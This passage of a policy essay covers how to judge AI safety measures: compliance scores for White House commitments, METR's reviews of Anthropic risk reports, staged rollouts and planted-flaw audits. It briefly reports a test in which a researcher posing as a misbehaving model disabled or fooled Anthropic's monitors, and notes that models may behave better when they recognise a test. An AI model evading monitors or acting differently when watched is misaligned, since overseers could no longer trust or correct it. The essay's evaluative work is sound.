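Because outcomes are so hard to judge, researchers have mostly studied compliance. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have their models tested for dangers, protect model weights from theft, research bias and support work on problems such as cancer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their compliance.

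The commitments did not specify what a company had to do to fulfill them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 (83 percent). The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent.

A zero on an indicator means the search found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise privately. This is most plausible for model weight security, because publishing exactly how a company guards its weights may help thieves. The average score there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some signatories also hardly develop their own models, so they have less to guard.

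The total scores aren't very useful to anyone with a particular aim. Taking steps to protect children counts for as much as testing models internally for dangers, so a parent and a biosecurity expert would both have to check the individual indicators behind OpenAI's 83 percent. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company may have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have acted differently without it.

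Companies have since written safety frameworks that are more specific than the White House commitments, but a company can rewrite its own framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's latest version dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be right in a field where knowledge changes so quickly, but someone who checked only whether Anthropic followed its current framework could find it fully compliant both before and after the change.

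The danger levels that trigger extra precautions can change too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. To compare a company's compliance over several years, researchers would have to score it against the old thresholds as well as the new ones.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has gone beyond checking compliance and examined whether a company's claims about risk are true. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, after rating it very low in February. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to be broadly and severely misaligned without anyone noticing, and that its safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining danger.

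In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from the outside.

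If they are right, the low rating is poor evidence that any safety measure worked. A model that can't do much damage poses little risk whether its safeguards are good or bad, and this protection disappears as models improve. The change from very low to low also doesn't show that the safeguards got worse, because the models had become more capable in the meantime.

The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

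METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim in February that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude automating research. METR got much wider access for its next review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. The threshold is not much use as an early warning if well-informed people still can't tell, more than three months later, whether the models had crossed it.

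Other experts have little chance of settling for themselves whether the measures worked. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, had argued in September that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra also thinks that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove. On this view, auditors cannot yet verify much and would be more useful producing new evidence.

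Some critics do not trust the evaluators either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, shares a building with employees of AI companies, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses the shared building and its staff's friendships in the industry, and its reviews are critical enough to suggest that these ties have not made it timid. The lack of authority is a more serious problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But evaluators who work at Anthropic by invitation still face the pressure that Rif Saurous described to California's senators.

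### Deciding beforehand how to judge

Lawmakers could make some of these judgments easier by writing down a separate success criterion for each aim before a measure takes effect, along with the data it needs and who will collect it. A testing law might require an annual count of the dangerous abilities that testers found and developers fixed, a yearly survey of injuries to users, and a record of how long each review delayed a release. Nobody would have to combine these into a single score. Setting the criteria in advance would also make it harder to pick whichever one makes the measure look best or worst once the results are in.

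Introducing a measure in stages would provide a comparison group. Suppose half of all companion chatbots, chosen at random, had to undergo audits a year before the others. If injuries fell from 50 to 35 per million users of the audited chatbots, and from 50 to 45 per million users of the rest, the audits probably prevented about 10 injuries per million. The other 5 would have been avoided without audits. Parents might reasonably object to leaving half the chatbots unaudited, but if there are too few auditors at first, some companies will have to wait anyway.

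This method works much less well for catastrophes. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a catastrophe at one of them would affect everybody. California's frontier AI law happened to take effect a year before New York's, but the same developers are subject to both and are unlikely to take extra precautions only for Californians.

Planted flaws can show whether an audit would detect a problem. Someone puts harmless flaws into a company's systems, perhaps by switching off a monitor in a test environment, and does not tell the auditors. If the auditors find 8 of 10 planted flaws and also 20 real ones, there are probably about 20 / 0.8 = 25 real flaws, so about five are still hidden. An audit that finds no real flaws is also informative if the auditors find all ten planted ones, because they can then be fairly confident that they catch at least three-quarters of flaws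 like those. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes a test in which a researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort.

For people who fear catastrophe, planted faults seem the most useful of the options lawmakers could try, because they produce results within weeks instead of centuries. But people can only plant the kinds of faults they have thought of. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, and one limitation Anthropic lists for its risk report is that this may happen more often than the company believes.

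A review date would require someone to look at the results. California reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year, but it doesn't review whether the law has made anyone safer. The date should depend on how quickly the data arrives. A year might be enough for data on near misses, while a change in hiring could take longer to show up.

Review dates also carry a risk. After three quiet years, opponents of a testing law could argue that it was never necessary, and supporters could argue that it had worked. By the calculation above, those years would favor the lower rate by a factor of only 1.03, so both sides would have little evidence. If the law expired unless renewed, opponents could end it by blocking the vote. Reviewers of measures against catastrophes should therefore examine planted faults and near misses, and should not count a quiet period for or against renewal.

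### Would stating the criteria reopen the dispute?

The parties to an incompletely theorized agreement reached it by leaving out their purposes. Asking them to write success criteria may restart the argument they avoided, and some measures might then never pass.

Policy scholars have long recognized this problem. Carol Weiss, a pioneer of policy evaluation, argued in *Where Politics and Evaluation Research Meet* (1973) that programs come out of political bargaining. Supporters have to win over people with different values and interests, so the official goals are often hazy, overambitious or incompatible. An evaluator who later asks for one clear goal is asking for what the supporters left out to get the program passed. In a 1995 article on how governments carry out policies, Richard Matland also warned that clearer goals can cause conflict, and that legislators often need wording that people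 can interpret differently.

But vague goals can cause problems after a law passes. In *Goal Ambiguity and Organizational Performance in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2005), Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey found that agencies with more ambiguous goals tended to perform worse, judging by surveys of federal employees. This is only a correlation. Some agencies do work that is hard to measure, which could make it difficult both to state clear goals and to perform well.

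Weiss and Matland make a good case against requiring the parties to agree on one purpose, but the case against letting each party state its own is weaker. Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs openly gave different reasons for backing the 1963 test ban, and the Senate still approved it without anyone having to accept anyone else's reasons.

The dispute is more likely to return over data. Listing criteria costs nothing, but surveying injuries costs money, and a company may refuse to reveal its near misses. New York's city council could have required employers to report whom they hired, but did not. Legislators who want the data will have to win agreement on it before the law passes, while companies that want the law for their own reasons still have something to gain by compromising. Once a measure is in force, a company has much less reason to hand over figures that might show the measure isn't working.

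Some agreements would fail if the parties had to write down their criteria for success. If one party wants testing never to delay a release and another wants it to stop dangerous releases, writing down both criteria will show that they can't both be met. In an emergency, it may be better to pass the law anyway and leave the criteria for the first review, as long as the law requires companies to keep the records needed for that review.
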